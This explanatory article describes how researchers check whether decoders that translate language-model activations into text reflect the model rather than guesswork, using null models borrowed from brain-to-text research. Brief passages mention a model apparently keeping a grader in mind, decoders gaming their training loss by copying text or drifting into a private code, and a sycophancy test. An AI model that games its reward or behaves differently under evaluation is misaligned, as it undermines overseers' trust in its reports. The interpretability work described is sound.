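# How to validate decoders that turn neural network activations into natural language

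## What does an activation decoder do, and why can a fluent reading mislead?

An activation decoder is a language model that turns the internal numbers of another language model, called the target model, into ordinary sentences. Researchers give the decoder some of the numbers the target model computes while processing a text. The decoder then writes a short description or answers a question such as "What is the assistant's goal?"

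Two research groups published general methods of this kind early in 2024, and by late 2026 AI developers were using them in practice. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes one type, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), as common in audits before a model's release. For example, while Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.8, NLA descriptions suggested that the model sometimes had a grader in mind, even though grading came up in neither the prompt nor the model's reply.

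A finding like that is useful only if it comes from the target model. The decoder is itself a capable language model and writes fluent, specific English whatever numbers it receives. A convincing sentence can therefore come from several sources, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector starts as an embedding, which represents the token alone, and then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from other positions, a small network transforms the result, and the layer adds what it computed to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next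 token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position.

Activations in early layers mostly reflect the token itself. In later layers, the vector for the word "bank" can also encode whether the passage is about a river or a loan, who is speaking, and what is likely to come next. The model card *qwen3.6 27b nla rl*, which documents an openly released NLA, describes a target model with 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 6,400 activations, or about 33 million unlabelled numbers.

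Older tools read activations more narrowly. A probe is a small classifier that tests for one property, which the researcher chooses in advance. The logit lens converts an activation into the words the model would predict from it. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features from a fixed list, and someone must work out what each feature means. A decoder that writes text isn't limited to a fixed list, so it can mention things that nobody thought to look for.

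An activation decoder can point researchers to an explanation they weren't looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran an NLA over one such conversation. They had not started with a question about the user's nationality, but the NLA's descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

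### Inserting an activation into an untrained copy

The simplest decoder is the target model itself, reused without further training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs the target model on a text and saves one activation. It then runs a model, often the same one, on a second prompt that contains a placeholder. At a chosen layer, it replaces the placeholder's vector with the saved activation and lets the computation continue. If the two models differ, a learned mapping first converts the saved activation to the second model's space.

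The second prompt determines what kind of text comes out. A prompt made of repeated words leads the model to repeat whatever is at the placeholder, and is used to identify the token behind an activation. A prompt like "Tell me facts about X" produces a description. Using a descriptive prompt, Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The text first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander.

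Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed nearly the same procedure at the same time, with a prompt that asks the model to repeat or summarise a message and the activation in the message's place. They also ran into the central difficulty. One activation produced the text "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation might have held that whole thought. It might equally have held only "Mount Everest", with the model adding the rest because such words tend to follow. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues score each word of the output:

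relevance = P(word | prompt, words so far, activation) − P(word | prompt, words so far)

The first term is the word's probability with the activation inserted, and the second is its probability with the ordinary placeholder left in place. A score near zero means the word was about as likely without the activation.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues give a similar caveat about their own method. Cutting the activation off from its original prompt prevents any more information from leaking in from that prompt. But the layers after the insertion can add information, so a correct output does not prove that all of its information came from the activation.

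### Training a decoder on questions and answers

Untrained copies are also brittle, because a model's early layers normally receive embeddings, and activations from the middle layers look quite different. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026; first circulated in 2024) addresses this by fine-tuning the decoder. On a test of identifying which famous person a model was impersonating, the fine-tuned decoder beat SelfIE by at least 76 percentage points.

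Fine-tuning a decoder requires examples that each contain an activation, a question and the right answer. Nobody has a set of known correct answers about what activations mean, so Pan and colleagues create one indirectly. They put an instruction, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", before an ordinary prompt, such as "What color is the sky?" The target model replies in character, and the researchers record its activations. Another language model, which sees the instruction, writes question and answer pairs such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The decoder then receives the activations and the question, and training raises the probability it assigns to the answer. The dataset has 16,732 examples, covering goals, personas and facts supplied in the prompt. In their main experiments, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the researchers take activations from layer 15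 and insert them at layer 0 of the decoder.

A decoder trained this way could learn to copy the instruction instead of reading its effects, because activations over the word "pirate" contain the word more or less directly. To discourage this, Pan and colleagues withhold the activations over the instruction in part of the training data and supply only those over the question about the sky. These still contain some information about the pirate instruction, which attention has carried forward. However, the target answers used in training still come from the text of the prompt.

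An activation oracle is a decoder of this family with broader training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a prompt with a layer number, one placeholder per activation and a question, for example "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?". At each placeholder they add the activation v to the vector h that is already there, after rescaling v to the same length:

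h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling lets one oracle handle activations from different layers, whose typical lengths differ. The training mixture has about a million examples of three kinds: the persona and instruction questions from LatentQA, yes/no questions about a text (such as whether a statement is true), and prompts to reproduce up to 20 tokens from just before or just after the activations. The third kind needs no human labels and can draw on any text. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights, and for an 8-billion-parameter model it took 10 hours on a single high-end GPU.

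### Natural language autoencoders

Question-and-answer training covers only properties for which researchers can construct an answer. An NLA is trained without such answers and consists of two models. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a text z, typically a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to rebuild h, producing a vector R(z). If R(z) is close to h, the text must have carried information about h.

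Both halves start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer has a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation in the place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study, plus a learned final step that outputs a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to minimise the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

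L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

E averages over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions the verbalizer writes for them. The researchers first scale activations to length one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that once both vectors have length one, the loss depends only on the angle between them, so it doesn't measure anything an activation's length might encode.

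A raw loss is hard to judge, so the usual measure is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation, and the denominator is the error from ignoring the text and always guessing that mean. If that guess has an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8, or 0.7. At an FVE of 0, the reconstructor does no better than guessing the mean, and at 1 its reconstruction is perfect. Because the denominator differs between models, the *qwen3.6 27b nla rl* model card advises against comparing FVE across base models.

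Training the verbalizer from a plain copy fails because the copy has never processed a mid-layer activation in place of an embedding, so it produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut text snippets at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary of each snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. However, Opus 4.5 never sees the activation, so the verbalizer is first trained on one model's guesses about the inner workings of another. The researchers told Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model reading the snippet would be "thinking about", and they admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness".

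After the warm start comes reinforcement learning, that is, training by reward. Each step has three parts:

1. The verbalizer writes a group of different descriptions for each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor takes one ordinary regression step, which moves its output for each description closer to the original activation.
3. Each description earns a reward that rises as its reconstruction error falls. The verbalizer changes so that descriptions with above-average rewards for their group become more likely.

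By the end, the NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable, let alone true. The two halves could settle on a private code, and in early runs without the warm start some verbalizers did drift into garbled text while the FVE went on rising. To prevent this, the researchers add a penalty to the reward:

β · KL(current verbalizer ‖ verbalizer after the warm start)

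KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty grows when the verbalizer favours wording to which its warm-start version assigns low probability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the penalty with keeping the descriptions fluent. It preserves the style of the Claude-written summaries, so an NLA's readability is not evidence of its accuracy.

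A decoder can also game the loss by repeating the input text word for word, since the same text would produce the same activation. Bazzani and Mossing list this among the degenerate solutions of the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see verbatim quotations in their NLAs' output, but these do not dominate. A complete copy would not fit, because the descriptions are under 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer. Whether a good reconstruction makes the individual claims true is a separate question.

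### Five routes to the same sentence

An invented example shows how much a single reading can leave uncertain. An auditor wants to know whether a small language model recognises a dangerous drug combination. A user writes to the model: "My father takes warfarin, and the leaflet says to report any bleeding. His dentist has prescribed metronidazole. Is that all right?" Warfarin thins the blood and metronidazole strengthens that effect, so the pair can cause serious bleeding. The auditor takes the activation at the last token and asks a decoder, "Has the model noticed a risk, such as bleeding?" The decoder answers, "Yes, the model has noticed a risk of bleeding."

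The target model may have combined the two drug names and worked out the danger, and the decoder may have put into words a result that the activation holds. Decoders can do this at least sometimes. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word appeared nowhere in the prompts, yet the oracle named it in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

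But "bleeding" also appears in the user's message, in the sentence about the leaflet. The decoder may have recovered that sentence from the activation and answered from it, in which case the auditor has learned only what the message already showed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) calls this text inversion and counts it among the main obstacles to evaluating oracles. Training encourages text inversion, because about 600,000 of the million training examples for an activation oracle consist of recovering nearby words, according to *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026). The same paper gives the example of a model that has just written "modular arithmetic" and is about to backtrack. An oracle that reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic sounds perceptive, but it may only have picked up the last few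 words.

Even without the leaflet sentence, the decoder can recover the word "warfarin" and supply the rest from its own training, which contains plenty about warfarin and bleeding. Its output would read the same even if the target model contained no information about the danger. Anthropic raises this worry in its account of activation oracles. A target model may represent several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, while the oracle makes that inference and reports it. The error is hard to catch because most decoders begin as copies of the target model. The two usually contain the same knowledge, so an answer from the decoder's training tends to be right about the target model as well. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, reserve the term "privileged information" for information that can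 be obtained from a model's internals but not by prompting it. This excludes both recovered text and the decoder's own knowledge.

The auditor's question also influenced the answer. It named bleeding and presupposed that there was something to notice, so a decoder with no useful activation could have agreed. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle about missing information in problems that were complete, it reported something missing 59% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their own question-answering decoders' scores by about 10% in either direction. They consider this a reason to prefer NLAs, whose prompt never changes and contains no hint of what the researcher suspects. An NLA's warm start still affects its output, but if that output mentions "risk of bleeding", the phrase did not come from the auditor.

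The last route can be detected only by counting results. Suppose the auditor runs 100 such conversations and bleeding is the correct risk in 60 of them. A decoder that always answers "bleeding" scores 60%, which could be mistaken for skill. Such base rates have affected published tests. Li and colleagues trained models on invented people with randomly assigned tastes, then tried to read those tastes from the activations with Patchscopes. Accuracy was at most 10% for countries, foods, drinks and music, but 24% for favourite sports and 27% for board games. The researchers attributed the higher scores to luck. The number of common sports and board games is limited, and the scoring allowed one attempt per layer of the decoder and accepted a match in any of them.

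A decoder's bias towards one answer can also hide a real signal. Bauer and colleagues noticed that oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to all kinds of yes/no questions. On a test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, one such oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But when they measured how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" or "No" in each case, it ranked a sycophantic case above an ordinary one 83% of the time.

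Several routes can contribute to one answer, and readers can't tell them apart from the text because the same language model writes it in every case. Users of these tools usually want only the first route, in which the answer is something the target model worked out. Each test that researchers have devised rules out one or more of the others. The auditor could replace the activation with one from a conversation about gardening. If the decoder still answers "bleeding", the answer came from its own knowledge, from the question or from habit. Removing the leaflet sentence removes the easiest text to recover, and asking "What is the model attending to?" removes the hint in the question. If bleeding is the right answer no more often than any other risk in the test set, a decoder that always gives the same reply can't score well. To exclude the decoder's own knowledge, the auditor could teach the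 target model about an invented drug with an invented side effect, and keep both out of the decoder's training.

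## What did brain-to-text research learn about telling decoding from guessing?

Neuroscientists had to tell decoding from guessing before activation decoders existed. A brain-to-text decoder converts a recording of brain activity into the words that a person heard, read or imagined. The recordings are noisy, and the language models that turn them into sentences can write plausible text without any recording. In one branch of this research, decoders scored as well on random numbers as on real brain data, and the original studies had not made that comparison.

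### Combining a weak signal with a strong language model

In 2023, Tang, LeBel and colleagues published the best-known decoder of continuous language, which reconstructs a story from the brain activity of someone listening to it. Participants lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood flow as an indirect measure of neural activity. A speaker can say several words in the two seconds between images, and the blood response to each word lags and spreads over the next few images, so nobody can read individual words off the data.

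Tang and colleagues therefore had a language model guess the words and used the brain data to choose among the guesses. Sato and Kobayashi (2025), in *Decoding Semantic Representations in the Brain Under Language Stimuli*, rebuilt the decoder with newer language models and describe how it works:

1. Researchers use about 16 hours of recordings to train an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from text. It takes the vector that GPT, an early language model, computes for each word in context, and predicts the response at each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue.
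2. For a new recording, another model estimates from the auditory cortex when each word occurred.
3. At each of those times, GPT proposes likely next words for several partial transcripts, and the encoding model predicts the brain response to each candidate.
4. The decoder keeps the candidates whose predicted responses come closest to the recording and moves on to the next word.

Bayes' rule shows how the two sources of information combine:

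P(S | R) ∝ P(R | S) · P(S)

S is a sequence of words and R is the recorded response. P(S) comes from the language model and measures how plausible the words are as English. P(R | S) comes from the encoding model and measures how well the words explain the recording. The decoder treats P(R | S) as a Gaussian distribution centred on the predicted response R̂(S), where Σ describes the size and correlation of the prediction errors:

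log P(R | S) = −½ (R − R̂(S))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (R − R̂(S)) + constant

When the recording is noisy, the errors in Σ are large and all candidates get similar values, so the language model largely determines which one the decoder picks. The language model also limits the candidates, because the decoder never compares a word with the recording if GPT gives that word a very low probability.

GPT's guesses were good. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned it on Reddit comments and 240 autobiographical stories from the same two series as the stories used in the scanner, though none of the scanner stories were among the 240.

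One sample of decoder output shows how decoding and guessing can mix. In the test story, the speaker and a woman are both fairly new to a neighbourhood in Florida, and both went to college. *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for one participant, the decoder wrote that "we had just moved from the us to a different state" and that the woman "had a degree in psychology". The recent move and the college education match the story, but the psychology degree doesn't, and a reader couldn't tell this from the wording.

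### Comparing the decoder with text written without brain data

To find out how much of a score comes from guessing, researchers let the same language model write without the recording and score the result in the same way. This is a null model. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MapGuide*, ran the decoder of Tang and colleagues on three participants and generated 200 random texts for comparison. They expressed the result as a z-score:

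z = (score of the decoded text − mean score of the random texts) / standard deviation of the random texts' scores

Averaged over four measures of text similarity, the z-scores were 7.4, 7.3 and 11.6. The decoded text also passed a threshold for improvement over random text in 83%, 84% and 88% of 20-second windows. Guessing can't plausibly explain these results, so the decoder gets information from the brain.

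The amount is small, though. When Mayo and colleagues replaced the brain data with random numbers, the decoder scored about 0.18 on BLEU, which counts matching words; 0.14 on METEOR, which also accepts near matches such as synonyms; and 0.79 on BERTScore, which compares meanings using a language model's vectors. *The Capacity of Thought* (Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) reports that with real brain data, the original study scored 0.23 to 0.25 on BLEU, 0.16 to 0.17 on METEOR and about 0.81 on BERTScore for one participant. The comparison is rough, because Mayo and colleagues averaged over several tasks, including imagined speech. Even so, readers need the random-number score to interpret a BERTScore of 0.81.

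The z-scores are still large because scores averaged over a ten-minute story vary little from one random text to the next. A large z-score is good evidence that the decoded text reflects some brain signal, but it doesn't measure how much of the text comes from that signal.

The null model also has to be tested on the same material as the decoder. Suvakovic and colleagues replicated the decoder on three other stories and got an average BLEU of 0.181 and a METEOR of 0.134, about what Mayo and colleagues got from random numbers. The replication may have decoded nothing, or these stories may be harder to match by chance. Only scoring random texts against the same stories could show which.

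Sato and Kobayashi found that the null model depends on the language model too. They compared a fine-tuned GPT with the same GPT before fine-tuning, Llama 3 and OPT, and built a null model for each by generating 300 texts without brain data. All four decoders beat their own null models. But the fine-tuned GPT had a higher raw BERTScore without brain data than the other three decoders had with it, although Llama 3 and OPT had predicted brain responses more accurately than either version of GPT. The fine-tuned GPT scored well because its training stories resembled the test story and its smaller vocabulary made matches more likely.

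Another check changed the participants' brain activity without changing the sound. Participants listened to a story while they named and imagined animals, or told themselves a different story. The decoder then failed to reproduce the story they were hearing, according to Doctrow's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, a report for the US National Institutes of Health. If the matching text had come from the language model alone, the distraction would have made no difference.

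### Teacher forcing in EEG-to-text decoders

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is cheaper and more portable than fMRI, and several groups reported decoding open-ended text from it. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, re-examined an influential design by Wang and Ji. Participants had read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences while an eye tracker recorded which word they were looking at. For each word, the decoder receives 840 numbers that summarise the EEG recorded while the participant looked at that word. A small network converts these numbers into input for BART, a pretrained language model, which writes the sentence.

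The original evaluation used teacher forcing. A language model writes one word at a time, and each prediction depends on the words before it. With teacher forcing, the model receives the true previous words, whatever it predicted itself:

with teacher forcing: P(word t | true words 1 to t−1, EEG)

without teacher forcing: P(word t | the model's own words 1 to t−1, EEG)

Giving a model the true previous words is a standard way to train it, because one early mistake then doesn't spoil the rest of the sentence. In a test, it reveals most of the answer. For example, one review in the dataset begins "Everything its title implies". A model that has just received "Everything its title" can guess "implies" without any brain data, and BART did so when its input was random noise. In real use, nobody could supply the true words, since they are what the decoder is supposed to find.

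Jo and colleagues repeated the tests with BART and two other language models, Pegasus and T5, on two mixtures of reading tasks. Without teacher forcing, BLEU-1, the share of matching single words, fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. BART's BLEU-1 fell from 39.3% to 13.7% on the first mixture, and its BLEU-4, which requires runs of four matching words, fell from 7.3% to 0.3%.

The researchers then trained and tested each model on every combination of real EEG and random numbers. These are the BLEU-1 scores, in per cent, on the first mixture:

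| Trained on | Tested on | BART | Pegasus | T5 | BART with teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 8.47 | 16.64 | 39.31 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 8.58 | 15.42 | 39.34 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 9.12 | 15.95 | 39.67 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 9.06 | 15.54 | 39.69 |

If a model trained on EEG has learned to use the recording, it should do worse when tested on noise than when tested on real EEG. A model trained and tested only on noise can still learn what the training sentences look like, so its score measures how well a model can do with that knowledge alone. For BART and Pegasus, training and testing on real EEG gave the lowest score of the four combinations.

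T5 did slightly better when it was trained and tested on real EEG, including on the second mixture, where it scored 16.76% against 15.70%, 15.86% and 16.26% in the other conditions. That could reflect a weak signal, but the lead over training and testing on noise was only 0.5 points, which is too small to rely on without several repeated training runs.

Sample outputs illustrate the failure. In one example, the true sentence was a lukewarm review of a film. With teacher forcing, the EEG model and the noise model produced identical garbled sentences. Without it, the EEG model wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946," and the noise model wrote about someone's degree from the University of Virginia. Both of these later outputs are fluent imitations of the Wikipedia biographies in the training data.

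*Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (*Scientific Reports*, December 2025) applies the same comparison and concludes that many EEG-to-text models do at least as well on noise as on EEG. This shows that these models weren't using information about words from the EEG, though the EEG may still contain it.

### Other ways to score without a signal

Researchers can still mistake guessing for decoding after they remove teacher forcing and add a noise test. Some of the clearest examples come from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and has usually been easier to decode than EEG.

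Sentences that appear in both the training and test sets can inflate a decoder's score. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a MEG decoder called NeuSpeech, which reached a BLEU-1 of 60 without teacher forcing. Its training and test sets contained different recordings but could share sentences. In a later comparison that held out a whole story, so that the test sentences were new, NeuSpeech scored about 5.

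Noise can also carry information through its length. Yang and colleagues report an audit in which a model had to pick the next token, given inputs of varying length. Its top answer was right 90.6% of the time with real MEG and 66.3% of the time with noise of matching length. Once the auditors gave all inputs the same length, the scores fell to 5.10% for MEG and 1.53% for noise, so most of the original success had come from input length. Real MEG still scored more than three times as high as noise. Random chance, which was 0.05% here, is a poor baseline because even the equal-length noise scored about thirty times higher.

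Activation decoders can leak length in the same way, because the number of placeholders in an activation oracle's prompt shows how many tokens the researchers sampled, even if every vector is noise.

Shuffling avoids some of the trouble with artificial noise. The decoder receives real recordings paired with the wrong text, so the input keeps its usual statistical properties and loses only its link to the answer. Yang and colleagues list one such study, which used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in four people during inner speech. The BLEU-1 scores were 26.5, 30.8, 19.1 and 23.0 with the correct recordings, and 22.4, 25.3, 18.9 and 20.6 with shuffled ones. The difference was significant in three of the four people. The third participant's 19.1 would look like a slightly weaker success without the shuffled score of 18.9, which shows that the decoder was almost entirely guessing.

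Matched controls can change which method looks best. Yang and colleagues compare three MEG methods on the same 172 sentences from one participant. The methods had BERTScores of 0.830, 0.828 and 0.820 with brain data as input, and 0.819, 0.825 and 0.794 with noise. The method with the lowest score on brain data gained the most from it, 0.026, while the second-place method gained 0.003.

Multiple-choice tests don't remove the language model's advantage either. Suvakovic and colleagues connected fMRI data to Llama 3.2, a model with about a billion parameters, and had the system pick the next word from 100 options. It was right 42.86% of the time, compared with 1% for random choice. When they replaced all the brain data with zeros, accuracy stayed at about 43%. The system also received a few preceding words, and a language model can often pick the one option that fits them.

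The team had anticipated this and hidden half of the prompt's tokens during training to force the model to use the scan, but this did not work. They interpret the slightly lower accuracy with real scans as a sign that the brain data influenced the output without helping it. A difference of a fraction of a percentage point is weak evidence for that, but the possibility matters for activation decoders too, because an output can change whenever the input changes and still contain no correct information about it.

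### Measuring how much signal a decoder needs

A comparison with noise shows whether the signal contributes anything. Mayo and colleagues wanted to know how much. Their method, BrainBits, squeezes the brain data through a narrow channel before the generator receives it. A linear map g compresses each recording x to a list of L numbers, and the rest of the decoder f works from that list. For each L, the researchers look for the map that gives the best reconstructions, where s measures the similarity between a reconstruction and the original y:

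maximise over g: Σ s( f( g(x) ), y )

Repeating this for different values of L gives a curve of quality against channel width. If a decoder makes broad use of the recording, its curve should keep rising as the channel widens. A curve that flattens early means the generator supplies most of the detail.

The curve needs two reference points. For the floor, Mayo and colleagues train and run the same system on random numbers. For the ceiling, they skip the brain and give the image generator the exact internal code of the true picture, which shows the best it could do with perfect decoding. A useful way to read a score is then its position between the two:

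(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the image decoder BrainDiffuser, scores on CLIP, a standard similarity measure, ranged from about 0.48 for guessing to about 0.88 for the best possible result. A reconstruction that scores 0.68 is only halfway between the two.

BrainDiffuser normally receives about 14,000 voxels from the visual areas of the brain. When restricted to a channel of 50 numbers, it kept 95% of its full performance on CLIP, 89% on pixel correlation and 75% on DreamSim, a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity. About 16 independent dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in those 50 numbers, compared with about 2,257 for the full recordings.

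The pictures are still more than guesses, because sixteen numbers that each distinguish only "high" from "low" could separate 65,536 kinds of scene, which is plenty to get the subject and layout roughly right. The generator then fills in details such as fur and leaves. Even the narrowest channels carried low-level properties such as brightness and contrast, but the type of object needed wider ones.

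The results differed for text, where Mayo and colleagues applied the method to the decoder of Tang and colleagues, which starts from about 90,000 numbers covering the whole brain. A channel of 1,000 numbers recovered 50% of full performance on BERTScore, 26% on BLEU and 20% on METEOR. These percentages are presumably shares of the gain over the floor, since random numbers alone reach a BERTScore of 0.79. The 1,000 numbers contained only about 5 to 20 independent dimensions.

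These results don't establish that text decoding draws on more of the brain than image decoding. The full text decoder scores so close to its floor that small fluctuations can change the apparent width of the channel a lot, and Mayo and colleagues warn that the method may overstate the width in such cases. They also had no ceiling for text, because this decoder ranks candidate words and has no internal code that they could replace with the correct one.

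Readers cannot tell from the wording how little information the decoder received from the brain. Given a single number from the brain, it responded to the Florida story with "i ran to the bathroom and threw up", which is as fluent and specific as anything it wrote with the full recording.

### How activations differ from brain recordings

The controls from brain research also apply to activation decoders. Researchers can replace activations with noise or zeros, shuffle them between texts, and hold back whole topics from training. They can also report the same decoder's score when it has no signal.

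Activations are much easier to work with than brain recordings. Running the same text through the same model gives the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences, whereas the fMRI experimenters played the test story five times and averaged the recordings to reduce noise. Their decoder then used only the 10,000 voxels that the encoding model predicted best, and each voxel pools the activity of many neurons. Researchers can record every activation at every layer of a language model, and they can generate a million training examples, while the fMRI decoder had 16 hours of listening to train on. When an activation decoder scores near its floor, either the chosen activation doesn't contain the information or the decoder fails to extract it, since a poor recording can't be the reason.

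Researchers can also edit activations, either by swapping a vector between two conversations while keeping the rest of the input the same, or by changing a vector and letting the target model continue from there. The nearest equivalent in the fMRI study was asking people to think about animals, which changes brain activity in ways nobody can precisely control. Researchers can also run an identical copy of a language model as often as they like, whereas a decoder trained on one person's brain did not work on another's.

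Correctness is harder to define. In brain research, the decoder is usually meant to recover the person's input, such as a story they are hearing, so experimenters can check its output against the recording they played. For the auditor in the warfarin example, recovering the input would be mere text inversion. The auditor wants to know what the target model inferred from the user's message, and there is no transcript of that to check against.

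The GPT model in the fMRI decoder had learned the style of the stories but had none of the listener's memories. An activation decoder that starts as a copy of the target model, by contrast, shares nearly all of the target's knowledge, and a noise test can't show when an answer draws on the decoder's own copy of that knowledge. A decoder that recovers only the word "warfarin" and adds the danger from its own knowledge will fail on noise, just like one that reads the danger from the activation.

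## Does the text depend on the activation?

If a decoder would give the same answer without the activation, that answer is not evidence about the target model. Researchers can check for this by removing the activation or replacing it with another vector, then scoring the decoder again. This gives a null score, like those from null models in brain research, and only the amount by which the real score exceeds it counts as evidence for the decoder. The choice of replacement matters because some replacements give much lower null scores than others.

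### Five null models

The table lists five replacements, from the weakest test to the strongest.

| Null model | What the decoder receives | What a higher score with the real activation rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No activation | The question, with an ordinary placeholder | Answers that come only from the question and the decoder's habits |
| Mean activation | The average of activations from many texts | Answers that fit what most activations have in common |
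| Random vector | Random numbers, scaled to the length of a real activation | Effects of inserting any vector of that size |
| Unrelated text | A real activation from a different text | Answers that any real activation would produce |
| Hard negative | An activation from a closely similar text with a different right answer | Answers based on the topic or on wording that both texts share |

Comparing the decoder's results with and without the activation takes very little compute, and SelfIE's relevance score does this for every word of the output. But a fine-tuned decoder always received an activation in training and may write nonsense without one. Its score without the activation is then too low, and the real activation looks informative merely because it is the kind of input the decoder was trained on.

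The mean activation is closer to a normal input. FVE already uses it as the zero point, but in place of the reconstructor's output. Feeding the mean activation to the verbalizer is a separate test, which would show what the verbalizer writes when the activation has nothing distinctive in it.

To make a random vector r of the same length as the activation h, researchers draw a list of random numbers g and rescale it:

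r = ‖h‖ · g / ‖g‖

Activation oracles and NLAs rescale their input, but in Patchscopes the researcher has to match the random vector's length to that of real activations, since an unusually long vector could disrupt the model by its size alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used random vectors to test a reconstructor. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in an NLA's descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the target model's activations, and found that this change altered the model's behaviour more than a random vector did. The result supports the reconstructor's mapping from the edited text to activations, but it doesn't test whether the verbalizer's text depends on its input. Random vectors also don't resemble real activations, so they share the drawbacks of the noise inputs in EEG research.

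Using an activation from an unrelated text avoids this problem, because the decoder still receives a normal input. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) worked with sets of 20 models, each fine-tuned to conceal a different secret word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had an NLA describe the difference. Researchers can use each model in such a set as a null for the other 19 words by counting how often its descriptions contain them. A common word is likely to appear by accident more often than a rare one, so a success on it would be weaker evidence.

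Researchers can also leave the activation unchanged and count how often the decoder's text gives wrong answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the NLA's descriptions of five conversations in which Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages for names of languages. The descriptions often named the language the model was about to use and almost never named other foreign languages. An NLA with only a general tendency to mention foreign languages would not have produced that pattern.

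Bauer and colleagues tried to build this kind of check into training. They rewarded an oracle for several qualities, including changing its answer when given activations from a meaningfully different context. The oracle improved on some tests and got worse on others, and they weren't confident that it had become more useful.

### Shuffling the activations

A null score varies from one run to the next, so researchers need to know whether luck could explain the gap between it and the real score. A permutation test estimates this from the test data:

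1. Score the decoder with every activation matched to its own text.
2. Shuffle the activations among the texts, keep the questions and right answers where they are, and score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle B times, where B is often 1,000 or more.
4. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairing) / (1 + B)

The p-value estimates how often a decoder would score this well if the pairing of activations with texts made no difference. The formula adds one to both counts because the real pairing is one of the possible pairings, so p is never zero.

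Suppose the auditor from the warfarin example collects 100 conversations about medicines. Each question lists four risks, only one of which is right, and the decoder picks the right one 62 times. The four options aren't equally plausible, and a decoder can often find the right one from the wording of the question. So it could score 62 without using the activations, even though uniform guessing would get only 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. When the auditor shuffles the activations, the decoder still gets 55 right on average. It gets 62 or more in 95 of 1,000 shuffles, so p = 96/1,001, or about 0.10, and luck could easily explain the result.

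The size of the gap matters as well as the p-value. The scale between floor and ceiling from brain research works here too, with the null as the floor and a perfect score as the ceiling:

(score − null) / (1 − null)

The auditor's 62% becomes 0.49 when adjusted for uniform chance and 0.16 when adjusted for the null of 55%. With 400 conversations and the same percentages, the p-value would probably fall well below 0.01, but the score adjusted for the null would still be only 0.16. Bauer and colleagues also adjust scores for chance in AObench, their test suite for activation oracles. Their best oracle averaged 0.435 on that scale, compared with 0.244 for one trained with the original recipe.

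If every conversation has the same question, the decoder needs to answer only once per activation, because shuffling the activations is then the same as shuffling the finished answers. The average null score can be calculated from how often the decoder gives each answer and how often that answer is right. For example, a decoder that answers "No" 90% of the time, on a yes/no test where "No" is right 80% of the time, has an average null score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%.

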